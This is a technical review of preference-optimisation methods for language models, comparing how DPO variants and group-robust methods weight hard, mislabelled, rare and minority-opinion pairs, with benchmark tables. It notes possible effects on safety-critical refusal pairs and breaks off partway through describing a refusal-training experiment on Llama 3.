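This is good evidence that the fading weight matters, since nothing else differed between the two runs. But four in ten pairs remained misranked, so most of the errors must have other causes, such as length, bad labels or pressure from other pairs. At a beta of 0.01, the weight also fades slowly, so HyPO has less to correct.

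HyPO and FocalPO treat difficult pairs in opposite ways, but they select those pairs by different criteria. HyPO boosts the pairs that the reference model ranks incorrectly, regardless of how their margins change during training. FocalPO reduces the influence of pairs whose margins have turned negative, whether or not the reference model ranked them correctly.

Yuan and colleagues also retrained FocalPO on four models, including base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. It beat DPO in 11 of 12 comparisons, so the improvement looks real. But SimPO had a better length-adjusted win rate than FocalPO on all four models, contrary to Liu and colleagues' results.

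### Wrong labels among the low margins

HyPO assumes that the labels are right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if a label is wrong and the reference model ranks the pair correctly, HyPO may amplify the error. FocalPO assumes roughly the opposite, that a strongly negative margin is a sign that a pair is not worth learning.

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) tested how well negative margins identify wrong labels. They reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their method, RW-DPO, lowers the weight of only those pairs with clearly negative margins. It flagged 30 to 31% of the reversed pairs, but also 11 to 13% of the unaltered ones. At best, half of the flagged pairs had reversed labels.

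Luo and colleagues prove that no such method can reliably tell from a single recorded verdict whether someone reversed it, even given the true margin of every pair. If the chance of a reversal is 50%, the best possible test is wrong 27% of the time at a true margin of 1 and 5% of the time at a true margin of 3.

Lowering the weights still improved the average answer. With 30% of labels reversed, DPO won 34.5% of comparisons against a DPO model trained on the original labels, while RW-DPO won 55.1%. Even without reversed labels, RW-DPO won 52.8%. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that slightly reducing the role of negative margins helps.

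Reducing the weight of hard pairs also weakens training on those that are correctly labeled. With 10% of the labels reversed, about three quarters of the weight that RW-DPO removed came from pairs with unaltered labels. FocalPO also keeps every pair in training, at a reduced weight. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that hard pairs still carry useful information and should not be removed altogether.

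### What chat benchmarks can miss

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores are averages over ordinary requests, such as AlpacaEval's questions about the best exercises for beginners and how long it would take to walk around the world. Suppose eight of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts (1%) concerned a dangerous subject, and a new loss function took the model from winning half of them to winning none. The overall score would fall by half a percentage point, well within the sampling error. The judge also compares answers by preference, so losing on a harmless question counts as much as losing on a dangerous one.

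The Chen study measured rankings on the helpfulness portion of Anthropic's dataset, and the pairs it prints concern subjects such as fondant, potatoes and receptionists. Its results show that DPO seldom corrects wrong rankings in general, but not whether this also holds for refusals of dangerous requests. Liu and colleagues write that future work should add safety data and more thorough safety evaluations.

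A method could do better on these benchmarks while neglecting rare pairs. Suppose that, in the earlier dataset of 990 common pairs and 10 rare ones, training on the common pairs has raised their margin to 3 and pushed the margin of the rare pairs down to −3. The rare pairs then have 17% of the total weight under DPO, 13% under FocalPO and 70% with the loss from the reverse test. FocalPO's smaller share helps if the ten rare pairs are mislabelled, but it does harm if they are the only examples of how to respond to someone in danger, and neither benchmark would be likely to show the difference.

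## UltraFeedback: what happens when the hardest comparisons are dropped

FocalPO lowers the weight of pairs that are hard for DPO. Selective DPO, introduced in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), goes further by ranking all the pairs by difficulty and training only on the easier ones. It was tested on UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs labelled from a language model's ratings. Models trained on the easier half scored much better on chat benchmarks than models trained on the full set.

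### Ranking pairs by held-out loss

Gao and colleagues first measured how long models take to learn pairs they are not training on. They define a pair's learned step as the training step after which its DPO margin stays above 0.4. They followed 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs through 40 runs, with ten training subsets for each of four models. The learned steps ranged from 1 to 948, and the runs learned the pairs in much the same order, although the models, training data and random seeds differed.

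Checking every margin after every update is expensive, so Selective DPO uses held-out loss instead:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a model on each half with ordinary DPO.
2. Use each model to compute the DPO loss on the half it did not see.
3. Repeat with two new splits, which makes six models and three losses for every pair.
4. Rank the pairs by their average loss and keep the lowest part of the ranking. For UltraFeedback, this was the lowest 50%.

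In each of the four models, average held-out loss and average learned step had a correlation of at least 0.92.

A pair's held-out loss depends on how much the model learns about it from the other pairs. The loss is 0.69 if training on the other pairs causes no net change in the pair's margin, and higher if it pushes the margin in the wrong direction.

A rare pair can therefore have a high held-out loss even if it isn't difficult. Suppose that in the earlier dataset of 990 common pairs and 10 rare ones, learning the common pairs doesn't affect the loss on the rare ones. A model trained on one half of the data and scored on the other learns from about 495 common pairs but only about five rare ones. The rare pairs' loss stays close to 0.69, while a common pair with a margin of 0.5 has a loss of 0.47. If at least 500 common pairs have a lower loss than the rare ones, dropping the half of the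 dataset with the highest loss removes all ten rare pairs, even if the model could easily have learned them from more examples.

### The gain from training on the easier half

The table compares win rates after training on UltraFeedback. Selective DPO used only the easier half.

| Model and benchmark | DPO | SimPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.5% | 20.8% | 28.9% |
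| The same, length-adjusted | 15.1% | 21.5% | 27.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 16.6% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 15.5% | 20.3% | 25.3% |
| The same, length-adjusted | 18.2% | 22.0% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 15.9% | 23.4% | 24.1% |

On AlpacaEval 2, Selective DPO beat DPO by 16.4 points with Mistral and 9.8 with Llama. Adjusting for length reduces these gains to 12.0 and 6.7 points. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers.

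The DPO scores in this table come from Meng and colleagues' earlier experiments, so the training runs may have differed in other ways. A more controlled test used the same settings for every version, with three seeds for each of four models. Including the hard pairs lowered the win rate on UltraFeedback by 9.4 points overall. Presenting the easy pairs in order of difficulty worked about as well as shuffling them, so most of the gain came from removing the hard pairs. The judge in this test was ArmoRM, a reward model, rather than GPT-4 Turbo.

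### Why the hard pairs do harm

Gao and colleagues tested three possible explanations by training Mistral 7B on a smaller, curated set of 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla. They ordered the pairs from easy to hard, and performance fell once the model reached the hard ones.

- **Wrong labels.** They reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still fell.
- **A sudden change in the data.** They filled part of every batch with randomly chosen pairs, so that the model saw easy and hard pairs throughout. This didn't help either.
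- **A bad learning rate.** Raising or lowering it neither prevented nor delayed the decline.

The label test can only rule out that most of the hard pairs' labels are wrong. If 30% of the labels are wrong, reversing all of them leaves 70% wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that in 20 to 30% of the pairs in popular preference datasets, a reward model scored the rejected answer at least as high as the chosen one. If all such pairs fell in the harder half of a dataset, they would make up 40 to 60% of that half.

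A more selective correction, which used ArmoRM to choose which UltraFeedback labels to reverse, also raised Mistral's length-adjusted win rate only slightly, from 15.1% to 15.4%. Wrong labels may still explain the most extreme cases. Gao and colleagues think two of the three Argilla pairs with the highest loss are mislabelled. In one, the chosen answer to a multiple-choice question is a gushing paragraph that begins "Oh my gosh!", and the rejected answer is "Yes."

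The researchers' explanation is that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla pairs, sorted from easy to hard. They then fitted a curve to the win rates to find what share of the data was best to train on.

| Model size | Best share of the pairs |
|---|---|
| 3B | 64% |
| 7B | 71% |
| 14B | 81% |

Larger models benefited from more of the hard pairs, as the capacity explanation predicts. But a larger model may also be better at learning a mislabelled pair without applying the error elsewhere. The best share of pairs to keep also depends on the dataset, since Gao and colleagues settled on 50% for UltraFeedback with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Difficulty rankings transfer imperfectly between models. A 7B model trained on pairs ranked by 3B models did slightly worse than one that used its own ranking.

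### Moving hard pairs to supervised training

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* proposes keeping the hard pairs but training on them with supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO. A pair counts as hard if its two answers received nearly equal ratings. In UltraFeedback, 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the total, had a rating gap below 0.5. The method, MixDPO, first trains on the other pairs with DPO, from the largest gap to the smallest, and then fine-tunes on the chosen answers of the hard pairs. Supervised fine-tuning raises the chosen answer's probability directly, whereas DPO can lower the probabilities of both answers.

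With Llama 3 8B, DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 9.4% on AlpacaEval 2, and MixDPO had 14.4%. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO scored 16.6%, below DPO's 20.4%. These scores are lower than those of Gao and colleagues partly because the judge was GPT-4.1.

The same experiments cast doubt on Selective DPO. Its raw win rate was 30.4%, against 16.8% for DPO, but after adjusting for length it was 8.9% against 9.4%. With this judge, longer answers could account for the whole improvement. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO scored 3.3% and DPO 19.5%, though a gap that large may mean the Selective DPO run was badly tuned.

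MixDPO's result is sensitive to which pairs receive supervised training. Raising the threshold until about half the pairs went to supervised training cut the length-adjusted score to 3.8%. Another test swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth, so that the latter received supervised training instead. The score dropped from 14.4% to 8.7%, below DPO's. Such a small change shouldn't remove the gain if supervised training on ambiguous pairs is generally helpful.

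### Amplifying hard pairs with a reward model

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, proposes to give hard pairs more influence. The method, MADPO, first trains a reward model on the preference data. Let h be the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. A pair counts as hard if h is close to zero, and MADPO multiplies its DPO loss by

σ(c × h) / σ(h)

The coefficient c is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. In Rho, the model is meant to learn a margin of c × h instead of h, which exaggerates subtle preferences and tones down obvious ones. The table shows the multiplier at c = 4, the maximum in one of Rho's experiments.

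| Reward-model gap h | Multiplier on the loss |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0001 |
| −1 | 0.07 |
| −0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 1.05 |

MADPO increases the weight of hard pairs by at most about 42%. But if the reward model scores the rejected answer slightly higher than the chosen one, the pair loses most of its weight. In practice, MADPO therefore acts like a filter for doubtful labels at least as much as it amplifies hard pairs. When the reward model scores the rejected answer far higher, the multiplier returns to 1. Rho added this rule because the formula would otherwise produce enormous weights for such pairs. In a test with 30% of the labels deliberately reversed, the rule kept the gradients stable, but it also gave the reversed pairs their full DPO weight.

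Rho tested MADPO on summaries of Reddit posts, not on UltraFeedback, using Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. MADPO's net win rate (win rate minus loss rate) was 31 to 35 points against DPO, but only 2 to 11 points against β-DPO, an earlier method that adjusts beta for each batch. Nearly all the improvement came from the part of the formula that applies to small gaps. With that part alone, the model's net win rate against the untrained model was 80 to 83 points. It was 48 to 52 points with only the damping of large gaps, and 42 to 45 with DPO.

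### Combining quality with learning progress

*Omni-DPO* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies two weights for each pair of answers. The quality weight is σ(η × rating gap), where the ratings come from a strong language model or a reward model and η sets the scale. The performance weight is a focal factor that shrinks as the model learns to separate the two answers. A pair therefore gets the most weight when its answers differ clearly in quality but the model has not yet learned the difference.

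If the ratings agree with the label, the quality weight lies between 0.5 and 1, so it can at most double one pair's influence relative to another's. The focal factor can change the weights much more. Applying it directly to the DPO margin made training unstable, so Peng and colleagues switched to average log-probabilities and a fixed threshold, much as SimPO does. They also added a supervised loss on highly rated answers whose probability had fallen below their probability under the reference model. Because of these changes, the gains can't be credited to the two weights alone.

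Three of the four methods have results for Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback. The last two columns show length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | What makes a pair hard | Treatment of hard pairs | DPO | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective DPO | High held-out loss | Removal | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| MixDPO | Small gap in ratings | Supervised training | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| Omni-DPO | Poor fit in the current model | More weight, especially if the ratings differ clearly | 15.5% | 23.8% |

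The DPO baselines range from 9.4% to 18.2%, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Removing hard pairs improved on DPO by 6.7 points, and giving them more weight improved on it by 8.3 points.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the methods select different pairs. Gao and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups by held-out loss and found that the rating gaps in the three groups largely overlapped. Peng and colleagues also found many pairs with a large rating gap that the model fitted poorly, and others with a small gap that it fitted well. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports a clear correlation between rating gaps and held-out loss, but many pairs can still be exceptions to it.

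The methods generally reduce the influence of pairs with doubtful or nearly tied preferences. MixDPO takes near-ties out of DPO training, Omni-DPO gives them less weight, and MADPO gives less weight to pairs where the reward model slightly prefers the rejected response. The methods differ on pairs with a clear, correct preference that the model has not learned. Selective DPO removes these along with the mislabelled pairs, while Omni-DPO gives them the most weight. None of the main results above comes from training on these pairs separately, which would test their effect directly.

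### Difficulty and importance

All of these methods try to improve the average answer. A pair's difficulty can be very different from its importance, as an example from outside language modelling shows. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains models on tasks such as choosing which stops to visit within a travel budget. The reward is exact because it is the sum of the prizes collected on a route. Training compares pairs of routes using a logistic loss and no reference model. The margin in the loss is 0.05 times the difference between the routes' log-probabilities.

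| | Trivial preference | Large preference |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in reward | 0.01 | 10 |
| Difference in log-probability | −50 | 0.01 |
| Probability the model gives to the correct ranking | 8% | 50% |
| Implicit weight | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The trivial pair gets nearly twice the weight of the other, although a thousand times less depends on it.

Zhang and colleagues correct this by multiplying the loss on each pair by 1 + λ × (reward difference / average reward difference in the batch). If these two pairs formed a batch and λ were 1, the multipliers would be about 1 and 3, and the weights would become 0.93 for the trivial preference and 1.50 for the large one.

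Reward weighting made little difference on problems of the size the model had trained on. With 100 possible stops, the average prize was 33.29 with weighting and 33.26 without it. On problems with 1,000 stops and no further training, the average was 99.6 with weighting and 41.2 without it. The tested version also includes a term that keeps margins from growing without limit, which may account for part of the gain.

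Language models have no exact reward of this kind, but some methods estimate the size of a preference. Omni-DPO does this with ratings. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgements about which of two preferences is stronger, and requires larger margins for the stronger ones.

Neither estimate necessarily reflects how much an error matters. Suppose two answers about a medicine are identical except that one gives ten times the correct dose. A rater who misses the error may score them almost equally. MixDPO would then train on the correct answer but not against the wrong one, and Omni-DPO would give the pair its lowest quality weight. MADPO's treatment of the pair would depend on whether the reward model scored the wrong dose lower. If few other pairs covered this medicine, the held-out loss would stay near 0.69 and Selective DPO might well discard the pair.

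### What the discarded half contains

Gao and colleagues do not break down the discarded half of UltraFeedback by topic or test how the models respond to dangerous requests, so the filter's effect on rare and safety-critical pairs is unmeasured.

Their appendix reports tests of the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which show what can happen to a skill whose pairs tend to be hard.

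| Model | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.4% | 43.7% |

Mistral's score halved, even though its chat win rate more than doubled. Keeping the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the missing mathematics pairs and partly to formatting, because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the scoring didn't accept. In the MixDPO experiments, the drop was much smaller, from 30.5% with DPO to 28.5% with Selective DPO. MixDPO itself reached 38.5%.

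The example pairs in the appendix also suggest that a filter can discard unusual but correctly labelled pairs. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty in the Argilla data, Gao and colleagues found correct labels on tasks such as adding a 15-digit number and translating Japanese into Filipino. Dropping the hardest half of the data would remove these pairs. But they print only three pairs from this part of the ranking, too few to estimate how many of the discarded pairs are rare.

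The filter could keep or drop refusals, depending on how many the dataset contains. If it contains many similar refusals, training on some helps the model with the others, and their held-out loss should be low. If it contains only a few, they may conflict with what the model learns from the other pairs. Most UltraFeedback pairs reward helpful answers, so a pair that prefers a short refusal to long, detailed instructions could easily get a negative margin and a high loss. The filter would then remove the pair for being an exception, which is also why it matters. Ordinary DPO would at least keep giving such a pair a high weight.

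The closest thing to a safety benchmark in Gao and colleagues' appendix is TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Selective DPO scored higher than DPO in one of the four models and lower in the other three, each time by less than three points. Accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of whether a model would help someone make a weapon. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* cites *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that filtering out difficult pairs can hurt DPO on tests of trustworthiness, but its own experiments don't include a safety benchmark.

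Gao and colleagues have released the held-out losses, so it would be fairly easy to count the safety-critical pairs in the discarded half by identifying the UltraFeedback pairs that involve dangerous requests and checking where they rank. Finding out whether removing them matters would also require comparing how the filtered and unfiltered models respond to such requests.

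## Majority and minority opinions: weighting the worst-served group

A pair may also stay hard because other people in the dataset chose the opposite answer. Dropping the hardest pairs then removes the less common opinion. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found that under ordinary DPO, the margins of majority pairs rose during training, while those of minority pairs stayed negative and kept falling.

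### Minority margins under DPO

The data came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions on world affairs that records what share of people in each country gave each answer. Yao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to turn the questions into short dialogues, with a reply for each opinion. They built separate datasets for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. In each pair, the chosen reply expressed an opinion drawn in proportion to its share of answers in that country, and the rejected reply expressed one drawn at random. The larger US version had about 177,000 training pairs.

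They trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B. A test pair counted as majority if its chosen reply expressed the most common opinion on the question, and as minority if it expressed the least common one. They also measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distribution of opinions each model produced and the distribution in the survey, which is zero when the two match. The table gives the distances for Pythia, with their remedy, GDPO, in the last column.

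| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO roughly tripled the distance from the survey. GPT-2 Large showed the same order in all three countries, with smaller differences.

Yao and colleagues conclude that DPO struggles to learn minority preferences, but even a perfect DPO fit would produce negative minority margins. Asked about the European Union's response to climate change, 56% of people answered "somewhat good job" and 8% "very bad job". Pairs that favour the first opinion over the second are therefore seven times as common as the reverse. As in the earlier example with ten raters, the opposing pulls balance at a finite margin, here log 7, or about 1.95. Pairs that favour the second opinion then have a margin of about −1.95.

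By the same reasoning, if each opinion has a single reply, its implicit reward settles at the logarithm of its share. DPO therefore multiplies the reference model's probability for that opinion by share^(1/β). If the reference model already matches the survey, the final probabilities are proportional to share^(1 + 1/β).

| Opinion | Share of people | DPO's best solution, beta 1 | The same, beta 0.1 |
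|---|---|---|---|
| Very good job | 6% | 0.9% | Below 0.001% |
| Somewhat good job | 56% | 81.5% | 99.99% |
| Somewhat bad job | 24% | 15.0% | 0.009% |
| Very bad job | 8% | 1.7% | Below 0.001% |
| Don't know or refused | 6% | 0.9% | Below 0.001% |

At a common setting of beta, DPO turns a 56% majority into near certainty. Weighting each pair by one over the share of its chosen opinion would cancel the rewards exactly, so all the margins would settle at zero and the model would stay as supervised fine-tuning had left it. In Yao and colleagues' results, the supervised fine-tuned model is much closer to the survey than the model after DPO.

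In GDPO, the model first outputs a marker for an opinion and then writes a reply. A calibration loss trains the marker's probabilities to match the survey shares, and a DPO loss teaches the model to prefer replies that express the stated opinion. Margins rose for both majority and minority pairs, because the pairs no longer conflict once the opinion is given. The DPO loss alone did not bring the model closer to the survey, so the closer match came mainly from the calibration loss. The method needs data with explicit opinions, and Yao and colleagues trained a separate model for each country.

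### Group Robust Preference Optimization

A developer may instead want one model that serves several groups acceptably. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapted group DRO to preference pairs for this purpose. (They abbreviate it GRPO, which is also the abbreviation of an unrelated reinforcement-learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization.) Like group DRO, the method minimises the worst-group loss. If L_g is the average preference loss on group g, the objective is

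minimise over models, maximise over weights: Σ α_g × L_g

where the group weights α_g are non-negative and add up to one. For any given model, the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Jumping straight to that extreme would make training erratic, so the algorithm moves the weights gradually, alternating with updates of the model:

1. Draw a group with probability N_g/N, its share of the data, and draw a pair from it.
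2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η × loss × N/N_g), where η is a step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Update the model with the pair's usual gradient, multiplied by α_g × N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g makes up for the fact that the algorithm draws small groups less often.

Suppose there are 800 majority pairs and 200 minority pairs, both groups start with a weight of 0.5, and η is 0.1. The algorithm draws a minority pair with a margin of −1. Its loss is 1.31 and N/N_g is 5, so the minority weight grows by a factor of e^0.66, or 1.93, to 0.96. After rescaling, the minority has a weight of 0.66 and the majority 0.34. The model's step on this pair is then multiplied by 5 × 0.66 = 3.3, on top of the implicit weight of 0.73.

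If the next draw is a majority pair with a margin of 1, its loss is 0.31, and the minority weight falls slightly to 0.65. The majority pair's multiplier is 0.44 and its implicit weight is 0.27. With both factors combined, the minority pair counts about 20 times as much as the majority pair, compared with 2.7 times under plain DPO. If the two losses stayed the same, the minority weight would typically reach 0.95 after 30 steps.

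### Results for the worst-served group

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on simulated preferences, using two groups, 300 pairs and a simple linear model. They compared it with plain DPO and IPO and with fixed weights of one over group size. When the groups differed only in size, the fixed weights did nearly as well as the new method, and in one setup its IPO version exactly matched them. When one group was also harder to learn, the new method's adaptive weights clearly lowered the worst-group loss. But in some setups the IPO version overfitted and chose worse actions for the worst-served group than plain IPO did.

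They then trained Gemma 2B on GlobalOpinionQA answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five random seeds, the group-robust version of IPO had lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst-served country than plain IPO, and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. They evaluated the models by the worst group, so the effect on the average is less clear. They acknowledge that the method can lower average performance and propose a compromise that weights each group by (1 − χ)μ_g + χα_g, where μ_g is a fixed weight and χ controls how much the worst group matters. They leave the choice of χ to future work.

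The second and fifth groups gained weight. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, with 712 examples, while China had the least, with 309, and lost weight. The method corrects for a group's high loss, whether or not the group is rare.

The test also left out minority opinions within each country. The chosen answer was always the country's most popular one, and the rejected answer was another option picked at random.

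### Whose view prevails

In these experiments, the prompt named the country, so the model could learn one answer for Japan and another for Egypt, even if the two were opposites. Group weights then affect how quickly and how well the model learns each country's answer, within the limits of its capacity.

Suppose instead that the prompt doesn't identify the group, and 80% of the pairs favour answer A and 20% favour B. The same margin between the two answers then applies to both groups.

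| Training | Margin in favour of A | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1.39 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| Worst-group loss | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Minimising the worst-group loss produces a tie between the two groups, whatever their sizes, so the trained model keeps the reference model's ranking. Weighting each group by one over its size gives the same result here. A developer who wants a different outcome has to choose other weights, which determine which group's preference the model follows.

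Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, simulated users who have different goals for a robot, such as moving slowly or quickly, but who all want it to avoid unsafe areas or speeds. The users compare trajectories, which are recorded stretches of the robot's behaviour. Lin and Brown prove that if the penalty for unsafe behaviour outweighs any difference in goals, a reward model trained on unlimited data from all the users scores every safe trajectory above every unsafe one, whatever the mix of users.

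The users' goals can conflict, and there the mix matters. Lin and Brown prove that the learned ranking matches one user type's ranking completely if that type supplies a share of the data greater than

(T − 1) / (T + N)

where T is the number of trajectories. N counts the trajectories that this type ranks between two others whose order is in dispute, taking the disputed pair with the fewest in between. With only two trajectories, this is a simple majority. With ten, the threshold is 90% if the dispute concerns neighbours in the ranking, and 64% if at least four trajectories always lie between the disputed ones. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller majority may also prevail.

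In Lin and Brown's experiments, one user type supplied ten times as much data as the others. The reward model still scored safe trajectories above unsafe ones, but it gave excessive scores to behaviour that the dominant users liked. Lin and Brown then used it to keep a robot safe on new tasks, by adding its score to a task reward that ignored safety. The imbalance worsened the normalised results by at least 0.1 on average. The results of their own method changed by less than 0.02. That method learns a separate set of skills for each inferred type of user and trains a controller to choose among them for the new task, without any weighting.

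They also ran a small language test, in which a model chose between safe and harmful replies to a single query. One user supplied 80% of the preferences and the other 20%, and both preferred safe replies. Training on the task reward alone gave a task score of 0.95 and a harm score of 0.24. Their method reduced the harm score to zero but also lowered the task score to 0.75.

This is encouraging for safety preferences that everyone shares, but the safety comparisons in these experiments were not rare, since every user supplied them. The proof also assumes unlimited data. When Lin and Brown randomly reversed some labels, safety got worse while task performance hardly changed. The three-answer example also showed that agreement between raters is not enough if the model can't fit all the comparisons.

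### Weighting pairs by the rarity of their category

Reweighting is easier to justify when the rare pairs don't conflict with anyone's preferences. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested it on PVminerLLM2, a set of models that label passages in messages from patients. Each label has one of eight codes, such as shared decision-making, and usually a narrower sub-code. Each preference pair compares a correct set of labels with one that contains a plausible error. They weighted each pair by roughly one over the frequency of the rarest code in its message, using the smoothed class-balanced formula of Cui and colleagues.

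The table shows results for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The F1 score combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds.

| Training | Code F1 | Sub-code F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 77.0 | 72.0 |
| Followed by DPO | 70.2 | 64.4 |
| Followed by DPO with rarity weights | 72.4 | 67.5 |
| Followed by DPO with a stabilising term | 77.9 | 74.4 |
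| Full method | 81.4 | 75.5 |

Rarity weights improved on plain DPO by two to three points, but the model was still worse than before preference training. The stabilising term, which raises the probability of correct tokens when it is too low, helped far more. So DPO's main problem here was that it lowered the probability of correct answers, which weighting the pairs doesn't directly address.

The full method, which also gives extra weight to the most important tokens, greatly improved some rare categories. Shared decision-making by patients, with 163 examples, rose from 31.1 to 59.0. But the rarest code, shared decision-making by providers, with 108 examples, gained only 3.4 points, and care coordination by providers, with 162, lost 4.8. Among the sub-codes, "build trust", with 37 examples, fell from 50.0 to 33.3. Fodeh and colleagues attribute such losses to the deliberately confusing pairs,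 which can make the model overcorrect between similar categories.

The paper gives no results by category for the weights alone, so the weights may have caused any of these changes or none. The scores for the rarest sub-codes are also very uncertain. The score for access to education, which has 13 examples, rose from 66.7 to 85.7, but one more correct answer among three or four test cases could explain that increase.

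### Small groups and noisy weights

Small groups can also make the weights unstable during training. In the earlier dataset of 990 common pairs and 10 rare ones, suppose both groups have a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, and η is again 0.1. The algorithm of Ramesh and colleagues draws a rare pair about once in 100 steps, and N/N_g for the rare group is 100. That draw multiplies the rare group's weight by about 1,000 and raises its share from 50% to 99.9%. The next 99 common draws bring it back to about 50%. The weights swing between these values even though the model serves both groups equally well.

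A smaller step size dampens the swings but also slows the response to a group that really is badly served. Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, propose three other changes:

- **Smoothed losses.** The method tracks a running average of each group's loss. Late in training, a new batch counts for only 3% of the average, so a single loss of 2.0 moves an average of 0.30 to just 0.35.
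- **Sparse weights.** Groups that are not persistently hard can get a weight of exactly zero in the competition for extra emphasis.
- **Bounded multipliers.** A group's training loss is multiplied by a number between 1 and a fixed ceiling. Easier groups keep a multiplier of 1, so no group's loss is scaled down to make room for another's.

They tested this with supervised fine-tuning, not preference pairs, on a similar set of patient messages with nine codes. Each training batch contained three examples, so most groups were absent from most batches. Standard group DRO lowered the code F1 of the three smaller Llama models by 1.9 points on average. STaR-DRO raised it by 1.1 to 2.2 points for the 3B, 8B and 70B models. The paper reports gains at all four sizes, but its scores for the 1B model fell slightly, from 77.9 to 77.8.

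The 3B model's losses show where the benefit arose. Rare codes have fewer than 50 examples, and frequent codes have at least 100.

| Training | Change in code F1 | Loss on rare codes | Loss on frequent codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 0.313 | 0.358 |
| Standard group DRO | −2.1 | 0.286 | 0.332 |
| STaR-DRO | +1.1 | 0.286 | 0.309 |

Both methods helped the rare codes by the same amount, but STaR-DRO did better on the frequent codes. This result is a good answer to the objection that noisy weights damage the rest of training, though it is weaker evidence that smoothing helps rare groups. The rare codes also started with a lower loss than the frequent ones, so they were not the hardest. As with group DRO on images, the benefits depended on regularisation, and a stronger penalty on large parameters lowered the loss for all nine codes.

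Noise affects the evaluation too. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of prompt optimisation, points out that a worst-group score depends on which group happens to come last and on how many groups there are. Ramesh and colleagues tested on a tenth of their data, about 50 questions per country. If a model's true accuracy were 70% in all five countries, the lowest of its five test scores would still average about 62%.

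### Someone has to define the groups

All these weighting methods need group labels before training starts. Trained annotators labeled the patient messages, and national surveys supplied the labels for the opinion data. Most preference datasets have neither source. Yao and colleagues suggest inferring opinions with software that detects a text's stance. Lin and Brown infer user types from each user's comparisons, which requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) avoids reweighting by judging each answer relative to the rewards of its own preference group, but it still needs a way to tell the groups apart.

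A high group loss can also come from disagreement within the group. If its members split evenly between two answers, and nothing in the prompt predicts who prefers which, the group's loss can't fall below 0.69. Once every other group is below that level, the algorithm keeps shifting weight to the divided group, although further training can't help it. The weights also don't protect a group whose needs change. *TPO* (2026) notes that group DRO assumes a fixed distribution within each group and doesn't model shifts in the group's prompts or preferences.

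For safety-critical pairs, the choice of groups could matter more than the choice of algorithm. Suppose a dataset contains ten requests for help with a poison, two from each of five countries. If the developer groups the pairs by country, those requests hardly affect any group's average loss, and the model can get all ten wrong without changing which country is worst served.

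## Training Llama 3 to refuse: which pairs caused the harm

Safety pairs can do harm even when no other kind of pair outnumbers them. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models with DPO only on unsafe requests. Whenever one answer refused and the other complied, they marked the refusal as better. Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 74.4% of these requests before training and 33.4% after.

### The refusal experiment

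The requests came from SORRY-Bench, a set of prompts for testing whether models refuse unsafe requests. About 370 of them were for training. Razin and colleagues built the pairs from each model's own answers:

1. The model wrote two answers to each prompt.
2. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not.
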